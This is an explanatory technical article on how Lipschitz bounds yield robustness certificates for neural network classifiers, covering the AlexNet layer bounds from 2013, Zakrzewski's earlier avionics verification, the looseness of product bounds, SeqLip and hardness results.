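# Lipschitz bounds as early certificates of neural network robustness

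## How a Lipschitz constant becomes a robustness certificate

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the constant is 5, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. For a neural network that classifies images or other data, such a limit supports a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no alteration of a given input below a certain size can change the network's decision.

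Certificates are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change a classifier's decision. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that alterations too small to see could make the best image classifiers of the day go wrong. They also computed layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds for one such network, AlexNet. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write that a Lipschitz certificate takes only a single forward pass to compute, meaning one ordinary run of the network on the input. This assumes that a valid Lipschitz constant is already known, and finding one is most of the difficulty.

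### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier maps one list of numbers to another. For a grey-scale image, the input has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The output has one score per class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. The margin over a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. When no rival is named, "the margin" means the margin over the highest-scoring rival. If a digit classifier gives "7" a score of 9.0 and its closest competitor, "1", a score of 6.5, the margin is 2.5. Altering the input can change the decision only by reducing the margin over some rival to zero.

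Each layer between a network's input and output typically multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a fixed vector of offsets (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions and the network follows one linear formula inside each, with kinks where regions meet. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the analysis can stop just before it.

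The size of an alteration depends on how it is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the two measures that matter most here. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms. Changing all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.05 has size 0.05 in the maximum norm but 1.4 in the Euclidean norm.

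*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses Euclidean test radii of 1.58 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 36/255, or about 0.14, for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). If spread evenly over the image, a change of 1.58 shifts every pixel of a digit by about 14 of the 255 grey levels, while a change of 36/255 shifts every colour value of a photograph by less than one level. Carlini and Wagner note that neither norm tracks human perception exactly.

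### Why an attack cannot supply the guarantee

The minimum distortion of an input is the distance from it to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Hein and Andriushchenko point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) that computing this distance means solving an optimisation problem that is typically non-convex and therefore intractable. In practice, people instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples.

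If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.8, the minimum distortion is at most 0.8, but the attack may have missed a closer example. An attack that finds no adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. For example, a training method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that succeeded every time. The adversarial examples had been there throughout, and the earlier attacks had failed to find them. Three years later, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) still reported that current attacks sometimes "drastically overestimate" the minimum distortion.

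A certificate has to give a lower bound on the minimum distortion, which is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Within the certified radius, the network's decision provably does not change under any attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the relation as a chain: certified radius ≤ minimum distortion ≤ distance found by an attack. Formal verification can sometimes close the gap. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used it to construct adversarial examples and prove that none lies closer. This let them show that adversarial retraining, a defence, raised the required distortion by a factor of 4.2. But according to Weng and colleagues, this kind of verification is practical only for very small networks.

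A certification method is sound if it never certifies a radius larger than the minimum distortion. Even a method that returns a radius of zero for every input is sound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls a certifier that certifies no input vacuous. A sound method is useful when its bound is tight, meaning close to the true value, rather than loose, meaning far from it.

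The guarantee has two limits. First, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that robustness never falls below the proved level "if the proof is correct". Second, the guarantee covers only whether the prediction stays the same, not whether it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if the network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate establishes only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. Similarly, the formula in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives every misclassified input a radius of zero.

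### The Lipschitz constant and the steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The double bars stand for whichever norm is in use. The global constant covers all inputs. The local constant covers only pairs inside some region, here a ball around one input, so it can never exceed the global one and is often much smaller. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) gives the reason: the global inequality has to hold even for inputs that are very far apart. Good classifiers may suffer most from this. Hein and Andriushchenko note that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and its global constant would reflect only the transitions.

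For a smooth function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant over a ball equals the largest size there of the gradient, the vector of slopes along each input coordinate. The change in output between two points x and y is the slope along the straight line joining them, added up over the line's length, so it is at most the largest gradient size times the distance. Short steps in the steepest direction come arbitrarily close to this bound, so no smaller constant works.

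The gradient must be measured in the dual of the norm used for the input. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, because if every pixel may move by ε, each contributes up to ε times the absolute value of its slope, and these contributions add up.

ReLU networks have kinks, where no gradient exists. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that the equality still holds if each kink is assigned all the weighted averages of the gradients next to it. A weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so, as *LipBaB* (2021) concludes, the constant can be calculated without the kinks. Software can still compute a wrong gradient at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch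 computes 2 at x = 0 because it takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be 0. They also proved that the weight settings for which this error can occur form a set of measure zero.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. This norm is the matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. Biases don't affect the constant, because they shift the outputs for any two inputs equally. The ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. If one function magnifies an input change by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they magnify it by at most L₁·L₂. Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound for the whole network, called the product bound.

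Certificates rely on bounds because the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Earlier work had shown that computing the exact Euclidean constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation when distances use the maximum norm or the sum of absolute changes.

### From margin to radius

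Take an input x with predicted class c and pick a rival class j. Write g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) for the margin between them. The Lipschitz constant of g is the cross-Lipschitz constant, a term from Hein and Andriushchenko; call it L_j. Now alter the input by δ. By the definition of L_j, the margin can fall by at most L_j times the size of δ:

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L_j · ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x)/L_j, so no alteration below that size can hand the decision to class j. Repeating the argument for every rival and keeping the smallest result gives

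certified radius = the minimum over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j

Weng and colleagues illustrate the argument with a double cone. Two lines with slopes +L and −L pass through the point for the current margin, and the graph of g must stay between them. The certified radius is the distance at which the falling line reaches zero. To certify a fixed radius ε, it is enough to check that each margin exceeds L_j·ε.

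For a linear classifier, the formula gives the minimum distortion exactly, because the slope of each margin is the same everywhere. If a local constant holds only within distance R of x, the certified radius is the smaller of R and the ratio, because the constant may not hold for inputs further out. The 2017 guarantee based on local gradients addresses how to choose R well.

Often the available constant L covers the whole vector of scores, measured in Euclidean length, and not each margin separately. An alteration of size ε then moves the score vector by at most Lε. The margin suffers most when this movement is shared equally, with the winning score falling by Lε/√2 and the rival rising by the same amount, for a total loss of √2·Lε. This gives

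certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove step by step. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the version for other p-norms, where 2 to the power 1 − 1/p replaces √2. When the maximum norm measures both inputs and scores, the factor is 2.

A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust, because the certified radius also depends on the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid Lipschitz constant for it must be at least about 146. They also plot a network whose layers all have Lipschitz constant at most 1. Its certified radius for the same image is about 0.24, which requires a margin of only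 about 0.34 by the formula above.

Because L is in the denominator, overestimating it shrinks the radius but leaves the certificate valid. Underestimating L enlarges the radius, possibly past the minimum distortion, which would make the certificate false. A certifier can therefore use any upper bound on L, even a crude one, but cannot rely on a usually accurate estimate that might fall below L. The same applies to each quantity used to compute the bound, which is why Murray wants spectral norms approximated from above.

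### An example with two inputs

Consider a classifier with two inputs and two classes. The score of class A is ReLU(3x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂), and the score of class B is always 1. The margin of A over B is

g(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂) − 1

At x = (−1, 1) the first term is 0 and the second is 3, so g = 2 and the decision is A. Distances are Euclidean.

| Constant used for g | Value | Certified radius |
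|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3√10 ≈ 9.49 | 0.211 |
| Exact global constant | 3√2 ≈ 4.24 | 0.471 |
| Local constant, ball of radius 1 | 3 | 0.667 |

The product bound multiplies the spectral norms of g's two layers. The first layer multiplies x₁ by 3 and leaves x₂ unchanged, so its norm is 3. After the ReLU, the output layer adds the two results with weights 1 and 3, so its norm is the length of the vector (1, 3), which is √10. The product, 3√10, is too large because no single change to the input can get the full stretch from both layers. The first layer stretches x₁ most, while the output layer gives the most weight to x₂.

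The exact global Lipschitz constant is the maximum length of the gradient. The slope in x₁ is 3 where x₁ is positive and 0 where it is negative, and the same goes for x₂. The gradient is therefore longest where both inputs are positive, where it is (3, 3) and has length 3√2. At the input in question, x₁ is −1, so x₁ stays negative inside the ball of radius 1 around it. The gradient is (0, 3) throughout that ball, so the local constant is 3 and the certified radius is 2/3.

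That last figure is also the minimum distortion, because lowering x₂ from 1 to 1/3 brings g to zero and no shorter move does. All three certificates are sound, but the radius from the product bound is less than a third of the minimum distortion. Tsuzuku and colleagues give the same ordering for networks in general. From smallest to largest, it lists the radius from a computed upper bound, the radius from the exact global constant, the radius from the local constant, and the smallest adversarial perturbation.

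The form with √2 also gives a smaller certified radius here, because the extra factor allows for a rise in B's score, and that score is constant. The whole score vector therefore has the same global Lipschitz constant as g, 3√2, and the certified radius is 2/(√2 · 3√2) = 0.333 instead of 0.471.

The cap at R matters at a different input, (−1, −1), where g = −1, so the decision is B with a margin of 1. Within distance 1, both ReLUs output zero, so g is flat and the local constant is 0. Raising x₂ to 1/3, a move of length 4/3, reaches the boundary, but without the cap, dividing the margin by the local constant would give an infinite radius. With the cap, the certified radius is 1, which is correct.

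Suppose a faulty calculation at the original input (−1, 1) gave a Lipschitz constant of 2 instead of the correct local value, 3. The formula would then certify a radius of 2/2 = 1. But the point (−1, 0.3) is only 0.7 away, and g = −0.1 there, so the classifier chooses B and the certificate would be wrong.

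## The layer-by-layer bounds computed for AlexNet in 2013

The product bound takes one number per layer, so anyone who has a network's weights can compute it, however large the network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed these numbers for AlexNet, an image classifier introduced by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

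The paper is best known for its attacks, and it gave adversarial examples their name. To find one, the authors looked for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the wrong class, and adjusted the weighting until the predicted class changed. In the AlexNet examples they published, the network labels every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508.

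Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. People could hardly read handwritten digits after noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added, yet a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero. A useful measure of stability therefore has to capture the worst direction of change, as the spectral norm does.

### Bounding each kind of layer

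The stability analysis takes up about a page near the end of the paper. It uses the product bound, so it mostly involves bounding the Lipschitz constant of each kind of layer in AlexNet.

For a weight layer followed by a ReLU, the bound is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. The ReLU does not increase the bound because it never increases the distance between two numbers. The distance stays the same if both are positive, becomes zero if both are negative, and shrinks if one is positive and the other negative.

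Max-pooling layers replace each small window of values with its largest value. Szegedy and colleagues argue that such a layer cannot enlarge a change in its input, because it only selects some values and drops the rest. This is true when the windows do not overlap, but AlexNet's windows do, so a change to one input value can count twice.

AlexNet also has contrast-normalisation layers, which scale values down where they are large. The paper models them as

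φ(x) = x / (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ

with γ between 0.5 and 1, and bounds their Lipschitz constant by ε^(−γ). This is correct. The layer is steepest at x = 0, where the denominator is smallest, and there it multiplies every small change by ε^(−γ). Having derived the factor, though, the authors leave it out of their table and propose to use the norms of the weight layers alone. The omission is harmless if ε is at least 1, because the factor is then at most 1. A smaller ε would have to go into the product.

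### The norm of a convolution

For a fully connected layer, standard software finds the largest singular value directly from the weight matrix. This is harder for a convolutional layer, which slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The operation is still a linear map, but the matrix for AlexNet's first layer would need 150,528 columns, one for each number in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

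The Fourier transform gets around this. It rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a convolution rescales and shifts each wave but doesn't change its frequency. For example, suppose a filter runs along a row of numbers and subtracts each number's left-hand neighbour from it. The filter wipes out a constant row and doubles a row that alternates between +1 and −1. No wave grows by more than that, so the filter's norm is 2. The largest rescaling gives the norm because, by Parseval's formula, the transform preserves Euclidean length up to a fixed factor.

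An AlexNet layer has many input and output channels, where a channel is one grid of numbers, such as the red values of a photograph. Each frequency therefore has a small matrix instead of a single scaling factor, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The norm of the layer is the largest spectral norm among these matrices.

If the filter moves in steps of Δ positions, called the stride, the layer computes its sums only at every Δ-th position in each direction. Groups of Δ² frequencies then become indistinguishable in the output, so their columns must go side by side in one matrix. AlexNet's first layer has 3 input channels, 96 output channels and a stride of 4, so the matrix for each group has 96 rows and 3 × 4² = 48 columns.

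The printed formula seems to have a scaling error. It multiplies the entries by Δ^(−2), but Parseval's formula gives Δ^(−1). Suppose a filter copies its input with stride 4. If an image is non-zero only at the positions the layer keeps, the output has the same length as the input, so the norm is 1, but the printed formula gives 1/4. Only the first layer of AlexNet has a stride above 1. If the code followed the formula as printed, the first entry in the table should be 11, not 2.75. It is unclear from the paper whether it did.

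### The eight bounds and their product

These bounds are from the final version of the paper, dated February 2014. For a convolutional layer, the size column lists input channels, filter height, filter width and output channels.

| Layer | Size | Stride | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 3 × 11 × 11 × 96 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 96 × 5 × 5 × 256 | 1 | 10 |
| Convolutional 3 | 256 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 1 | 7 |
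| Convolutional 4 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 | 1 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9216 × 4096 | – | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4096 × 4096 | – | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4096 × 1000 | – | 4 |

The paper lists the bounds in a table but does not give their product. Multiplying them gives 15,881 for the five convolutional layers and 49.9 for the three fully connected layers, for a total product of 792,792, or about 7.9 × 10⁵. The product is large because it has eight factors, even though none is alarming on its own.

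Balan (2017), in the lecture slides *When Harmonic Analysis Meets Machine Learning*, multiplies the bounds in the table and gets 5,612,006. His slides use an earlier version of the table, with 20 for the first layer and 7.3 for the fourth. The other six entries are the same, so almost all of the sevenfold difference in the product comes from the first layer. The final version does not explain the revision. It still includes the remark that "instabilities can appear as soon as in the first convolutional layer", which fits a bound of 20 better than the revised bound of 2.75, the smallest in the table.

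The bounds also apply to only one set of trained weights. Zou, Balan and Singh (2019), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted the same Fourier calculation to another trained copy of AlexNet, without contrast normalisation, and stopped after the last convolutional layer. Their bound was 2.51 × 10³, about a sixth of the 15,881 for the same five layers in the 2014 table. For GoogleNet, a deeper network, their bound was 9.67 × 10¹².

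### The certified radius beside the observed distortion

Turning the product into a certified radius requires a margin, and the paper reports none. Suppose the margin is 10, close to the 10.2 that Brau and colleagues' ResNet-56 had on one CIFAR-10 image. The product bounds the movement of the whole score vector, so the formula with √2 applies:

certified radius = 10 / (√2 × 792,792) ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁶

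The smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record is one level in one colour value of one pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, that change has size 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is 440 times the certified radius. The certified ball around the image therefore contains no other 8-bit image. Certifying even that change would require a margin of about 4,400.

Comparing the radius with the attacks requires converting the attacks' distortion to a Euclidean distance. For handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues define distortion as the square root of the average squared change over all pixels. If their AlexNet figure follows the same definition over 150,528 values, the average adversarial change has a Euclidean size of 0.006508 × √150,528, or about 2.5, which is some 280,000 times the certified radius.

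That ratio rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a good deal more than others.

| Assumption changed | Certified radius | Observed distortion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 280,000 |
| The margin is 100 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 28,000 |
| 0.006508 is already a Euclidean length | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0065 | 730 |
| The earlier table is the right one | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 2 million |
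| The weights expect pixel values from 0 to 255 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 | 72 million |

The root-mean-square reading is probably right. Zou and colleagues made adversarial examples for their copy of AlexNet by moving each of 50 images along the direction to which the network's output was locally most sensitive. The smallest moves that changed the class had Euclidean sizes on the order of 1,000, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives about 4, which is close to 2.5 and hundreds of times larger than 0.0065. The two experiments used different weights and searches, so their results can be compared only roughly.

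The attack in the 2013 paper keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but the paper does not state whether the weights behind the table take inputs on that scale. If they expect values up to 255, as in Zou and colleagues' copy, the network's output changes 255 times as fast per unit on the 0-to-1 scale, and the radius shrinks by the same factor. The exact input size has little effect, since the 227-by-227-pixel images that Zou and colleagues used would raise the distortion only from 2.53 to 2.56.

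Under each of these assumptions, the certified distance is at least hundreds of times smaller than the observed distortion. The looseness of the bound may not explain the whole gap, because the attack may have missed closer adversarial examples. The attack also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If an image has a margin of 10 and an adversarial example at distance 2.5, the Lipschitz constant of the score vector must be at least 10 / (√2 × 2.5), or about 2.8. In that case, the constant lies somewhere between 2.8 and 792,792. It is probably much nearer the lower end, since the layers rarely all stretch the same change by their maximum.

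### In what sense this was a certificate

Szegedy and colleagues described the table as a way to "measure and control" the network's stability, not as a certificate for any image. They wrote that large bounds "do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", whereas small bounds "guarantee that no such examples can appear".

The second statement doesn't account for the margin, which is missing from the stability analysis. A bound is small or large only in relation to the margin. For example, dividing all the weights and biases of AlexNet's last layer by 1,000 would reduce the product bound from 792,792 to 793. But every score and every margin would also fall by a factor of 1,000, so the network would make the same decisions and have the same adversarial examples.

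Even so, the missing step is short, since anyone with the trained network could have read off an image's margin and computed the radius. Apart from the faults in the bound, the result would have been a valid certificate. So it seems fair to call the 2013 analysis an unfinished and untested certification method, though it would have certified almost nothing.

Zou and colleagues describe the table as using the large bound of each layer to illustrate that AlexNet could be very unstable. The bounds cannot show that it was, because a network with a product bound of 7.9 × 10⁵ may be quite stable and simply have a loose bound. The evidence that AlexNet was unstable came from the adversarial examples, and the 2013 paper claims only that the bounds are consistent with them. It adds that the bounds are not meant to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

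Based on this analysis, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggests penalising each layer's upper bound during training, which might improve generalisation (performance on new data). It reports no experiment testing this. Later researchers trained networks with small layer norms partly for a different purpose, to get useful certificates.

### An earlier use of slope bounds

More than a decade before 2013, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked on aircraft fuel systems at Goodrich Aerospace, had used Lipschitz constants to prove facts about trained neural networks. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, checks a network on a uniform grid of test points and uses "maximal growth rates" to bound its error between those points. Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, sets out the full procedure.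 Its European record, Global Patent Index's *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), dates the original American application to 16 December 1999.

The practical problem was to replace a large look-up table in flight software with a small neural network. In one example, the network calculates the quantity of fuel in a tank from three numbers describing the plane of the fuel surface. Aviation authorities would want to know that no combination of inputs could produce a wildly wrong answer.

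Zakrzewski's networks have a single hidden layer and one output. One of his formulas for the Lipschitz constant multiplies the steepest slope of the activation function, the length of the output weight vector, and a term computed from the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, where W is the hidden layer's weight matrix. The square root of that eigenvalue is the spectral norm of W, so this is the product bound for a small network. The patent also gives a cruder formula that uses only sums of squared weights, in case the eigenvalue software could not be certified.

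The proof then divides the range of permitted inputs into small rectangular cells and runs the network at every corner. Inside a cell, the output can differ from the average over the corners by at most the Lipschitz constant times the largest average distance from any point in the cell to its corners. With a single input, the constant confines the graph to a double cone around each test point, so the graph must stay where neighbouring cones overlap. Weng and colleagues later used the same double cone to explain certified radii. To check the network against the look-up table, Zakrzewski bounds how fast the slopes of the two functions can change. He also proposes local constants, because most neurons never reach their steepest slope within a small cell.

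Zakrzewski computed a Lipschitz bound from the weights of a trained network before Szegedy and colleagues did, and unlike them, he used it to prove a guarantee about the outputs. Their 2013 paper does not cite him. But his guarantee concerned the accuracy of a numerical output over a whole range of inputs, and did not involve classes, margins or inputs chosen to cause an error. The 2013 paper applied layer norms to a deep image classifier and connected them with adversarial examples.

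A loose constant is also a bigger problem for AlexNet than it was for Zakrzewski. When his bounds came out too wide, he could make the cells smaller and run the network at more points. With three inputs, a hundred points along each axis means a million runs, which is feasible for a small network. An AlexNet image has 150,528 inputs, so even two points along each axis would require 2 to the power 150,528 runs.

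## Why multiplying layer norms overshoots

A product bound of 792,792 alone doesn't show whether AlexNet is very steep or the bound is very loose. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) tried to find out which in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. They wrote AutoLip, a general program that computes the product bound, and derived SeqLip, a tighter bound. They then compared both bounds with the steepest slopes they could find by searching.

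AutoLip works through a computation from the input onwards and stores a Lipschitz bound for each intermediate result. Where a step combines several earlier results, AutoLip multiplies each result's bound by the step's steepest possible slope with respect to that result, then adds up the products. It can therefore handle networks whose layers branch and rejoin. For a plain chain of layers with ReLUs, each sum has only one term, and AutoLip returns the product bound, apart from any error from approximating the spectral norms by power iteration.

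The bound is sometimes exact. For ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω·sin(x)|, AutoLip returns 1 + ω, which is the true Lipschitz constant because at some large values of x all the parts come arbitrarily close to their steepest slopes at the same time.

### Where the product goes wrong

Within one linear region, a ReLU network with K weight matrices has the gradient

J = M_K · D_(K−1) · M_(K−1) ⋯ D₁ · M₁

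where M_k is the weight matrix of layer k. Each D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on (its input is positive) and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. The full list of ones and zeros is the activation pattern. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of J over all the patterns that inputs can produce, while the product bound multiplies the norms of the M's and ignores the D's.

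**Misaligned directions.** Each weight matrix stretches one input direction most and maps it to an output direction. The product bound is exact only if, throughout the network, that output direction, after the ReLUs, is the one the next matrix stretches most. The two layers in the earlier example stretched different directions most, and a match is even less likely in wide layers. AlexNet's first two fully connected layers are 4,096 units wide, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 1/64.

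A ReLU that is off still outputs zero after a small change to its input, so it removes one coordinate of the change. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the product bound's looseness to this effect. The bound holds for any activation function with Lipschitz constant 1 and doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. It would be equally valid if every ReLU were replaced by an absolute value, which removes no coordinates.

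Zou and colleagues tested their copies of AlexNet and GoogleNet with and without ReLUs. For random pairs of images, they divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. Removing the ReLUs raised the largest ratio from 0.0073 to 0.091 for AlexNet, and from 0.048 to 1,100 for GoogleNet. This suggests that ReLUs shrink distances a great deal. But the test can't establish how much of the bound's looseness is due to ReLUs, because the networks weren't trained to work without them and pairs of unrelated photographs don't probe the direction in which the output changes fastest.

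The product of layer norms can overshoot because it allows for activation patterns that no input produces. For example, the identity function can be written as a small network, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The slope would be 2 if both ReLUs were active at once, but no input activates both.

In larger networks, inputs can't produce almost any of the conceivable patterns. One network that Scaman and Virmaux trained has two inputs and, if "ten layers" means ten weight matrices, nine hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Its 180 ReLUs have about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ conceivable patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that before training, the average number of patterns that inputs produce is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power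 of the number of inputs. For this network, that is 180², or 32,400. In their experiments, the estimate also held during training.

These losses multiply as layers are added. If copies of the identity network are chained together to make ten ReLU layers, the function is still x, but the product bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) gives a less artificial example, using networks built to approximate x² between 0 and 1 whose Lipschitz constants are known. With one ReLU layer, the constant is 1.5 and the product of the layer norms is 3. With six, the constant is 1.98 and the product is 2,049. Each further layer roughly quadruples the product, while the true constant approaches 2.

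### SeqLip

SeqLip recovers part of the loss by treating neighbouring layers in pairs. It works as follows:

1. Take the formula for J and let every ReLU have any slope between 0 and 1, whether or not an input produces that combination. The largest norm over all combinations can't be below the true constant.
2. Decompose each weight matrix as M = U·Σ·Vᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Vᵀ and U only rotate or reflect, and Σ does all the stretching, along fixed axes.
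3. Split each inner Σ into √Σ · √Σ. One half goes to the ReLU layer before the matrix and the other to the ReLU layer after it. The first and last matrices have only one neighbouring ReLU layer, which gets the whole of Σ.
4. For each ReLU layer separately, find the pattern that gives the largest norm for the piece around it. For an inner layer, this piece is √Σ_(k+1) · V_(k+1)ᵀ · D_k · U_k · √Σ_k. Then multiply the results.

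The answer never exceeds the product bound, because no piece can stretch a vector by more than the product of the largest entries in its two stretching matrices. Step 4 also makes the search much smaller. The worst case is always a pattern of zeros and ones, so a layer of 20 neurons has about a million candidates, and a program can try them all. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search to approximate the worst pattern. They found that its result was within 1% of the exact SeqLip value wherever they could compute both.

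In the earlier example with two inputs, SeqLip gives 3√2, the exact global constant, whereas the product bound gave 3√10. SeqLip does not improve the bound for the chain of identity networks. The directions there align perfectly, so the entire overestimate comes from step 1, which allows activation patterns that no input produces.

How much can SeqLip save at best? Suppose that each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others. Let u be the direction in which one matrix sends its most-stretched change, and v the direction that the next matrix stretches most, both of length 1. The ReLU layer between them then multiplies the bound by

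max over patterns σ of |σ₁u₁v₁ + σ₂u₂v₂ + ⋯ + σₙuₙvₙ|

where each σᵢ is 0 or 1. The worst pattern keeps the terms of one sign and deletes the rest. If u and v are random and n is large, each term has an average absolute value of about 2/(πn), so the n absolute values add up to about 2/π. Half of this belongs to the positive terms, which leaves 1/π, or 0.32.

With no ReLUs, the positive and negative terms would nearly cancel, and the sum would be around 1/√n. So for two random directions, the worst ReLU pattern passes on more of the stretch than a purely linear network would. This is still π times less than in the product bound, and the factor recurs at every ReLU layer. Five weight matrices have four ReLU layers between them, so the total reduction is a factor of π⁴, or nearly 100.

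Scaman and Virmaux checked this on artificial networks with 100 neurons per layer. Each weight matrix had random singular vectors, a largest singular value of 1, and all other singular values equal to some smaller number r, so the product bound is 1 at any depth. When r was small, SeqLip fell with depth about as fast as the formula predicts.

The bound shrinks much less for ordinary weight matrices, because their other singular values are not negligible and the directions in different layers are not independent. Treating the ReLU layers separately also makes the estimate larger. Pintore and Després drew 1,000 networks with random weights and two ReLU layers, small enough to try every pattern in both layers jointly. The largest norm averaged 14% of the product of the layer norms, compared with 33% for SeqLip.

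### Why nobody simply computes the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for networks with two weight matrices. An algorithm that computed this constant quickly for every such network would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

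The proof uses a network whose output simply adds up its ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ReLU(a₂·x) + ⋯ + ReLU(aₙ·x)

Each ReLU adds its weight vector aⱼ to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off, so the gradient is always the sum of some subset of these vectors. If the vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), every subset occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest subset sum. The earlier example has this form, apart from the constant −1, with the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), and its longest sum includes both.

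Choosing the vectors with the longest sum is hard when many vectors point in many directions, because adding a vector can lengthen one sum and shorten another. The squared length of the sum is σᵀHσ, where σ marks which vectors are included and H holds their dot products. Maximising this over all σ with entries between 0 and 1 is a standard NP-hard problem, and the maximum is always reached when every entry is 0 or 1. The difficulty comes from the number of subsets, about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons, and not from unreachable patterns.

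Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) later showed, in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, that for the same kind of network, deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold stays hard even when all weights are whole numbers and each neuron has at most nine non-zero weights. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the earlier hardness result from Euclidean distance to all p-norms.

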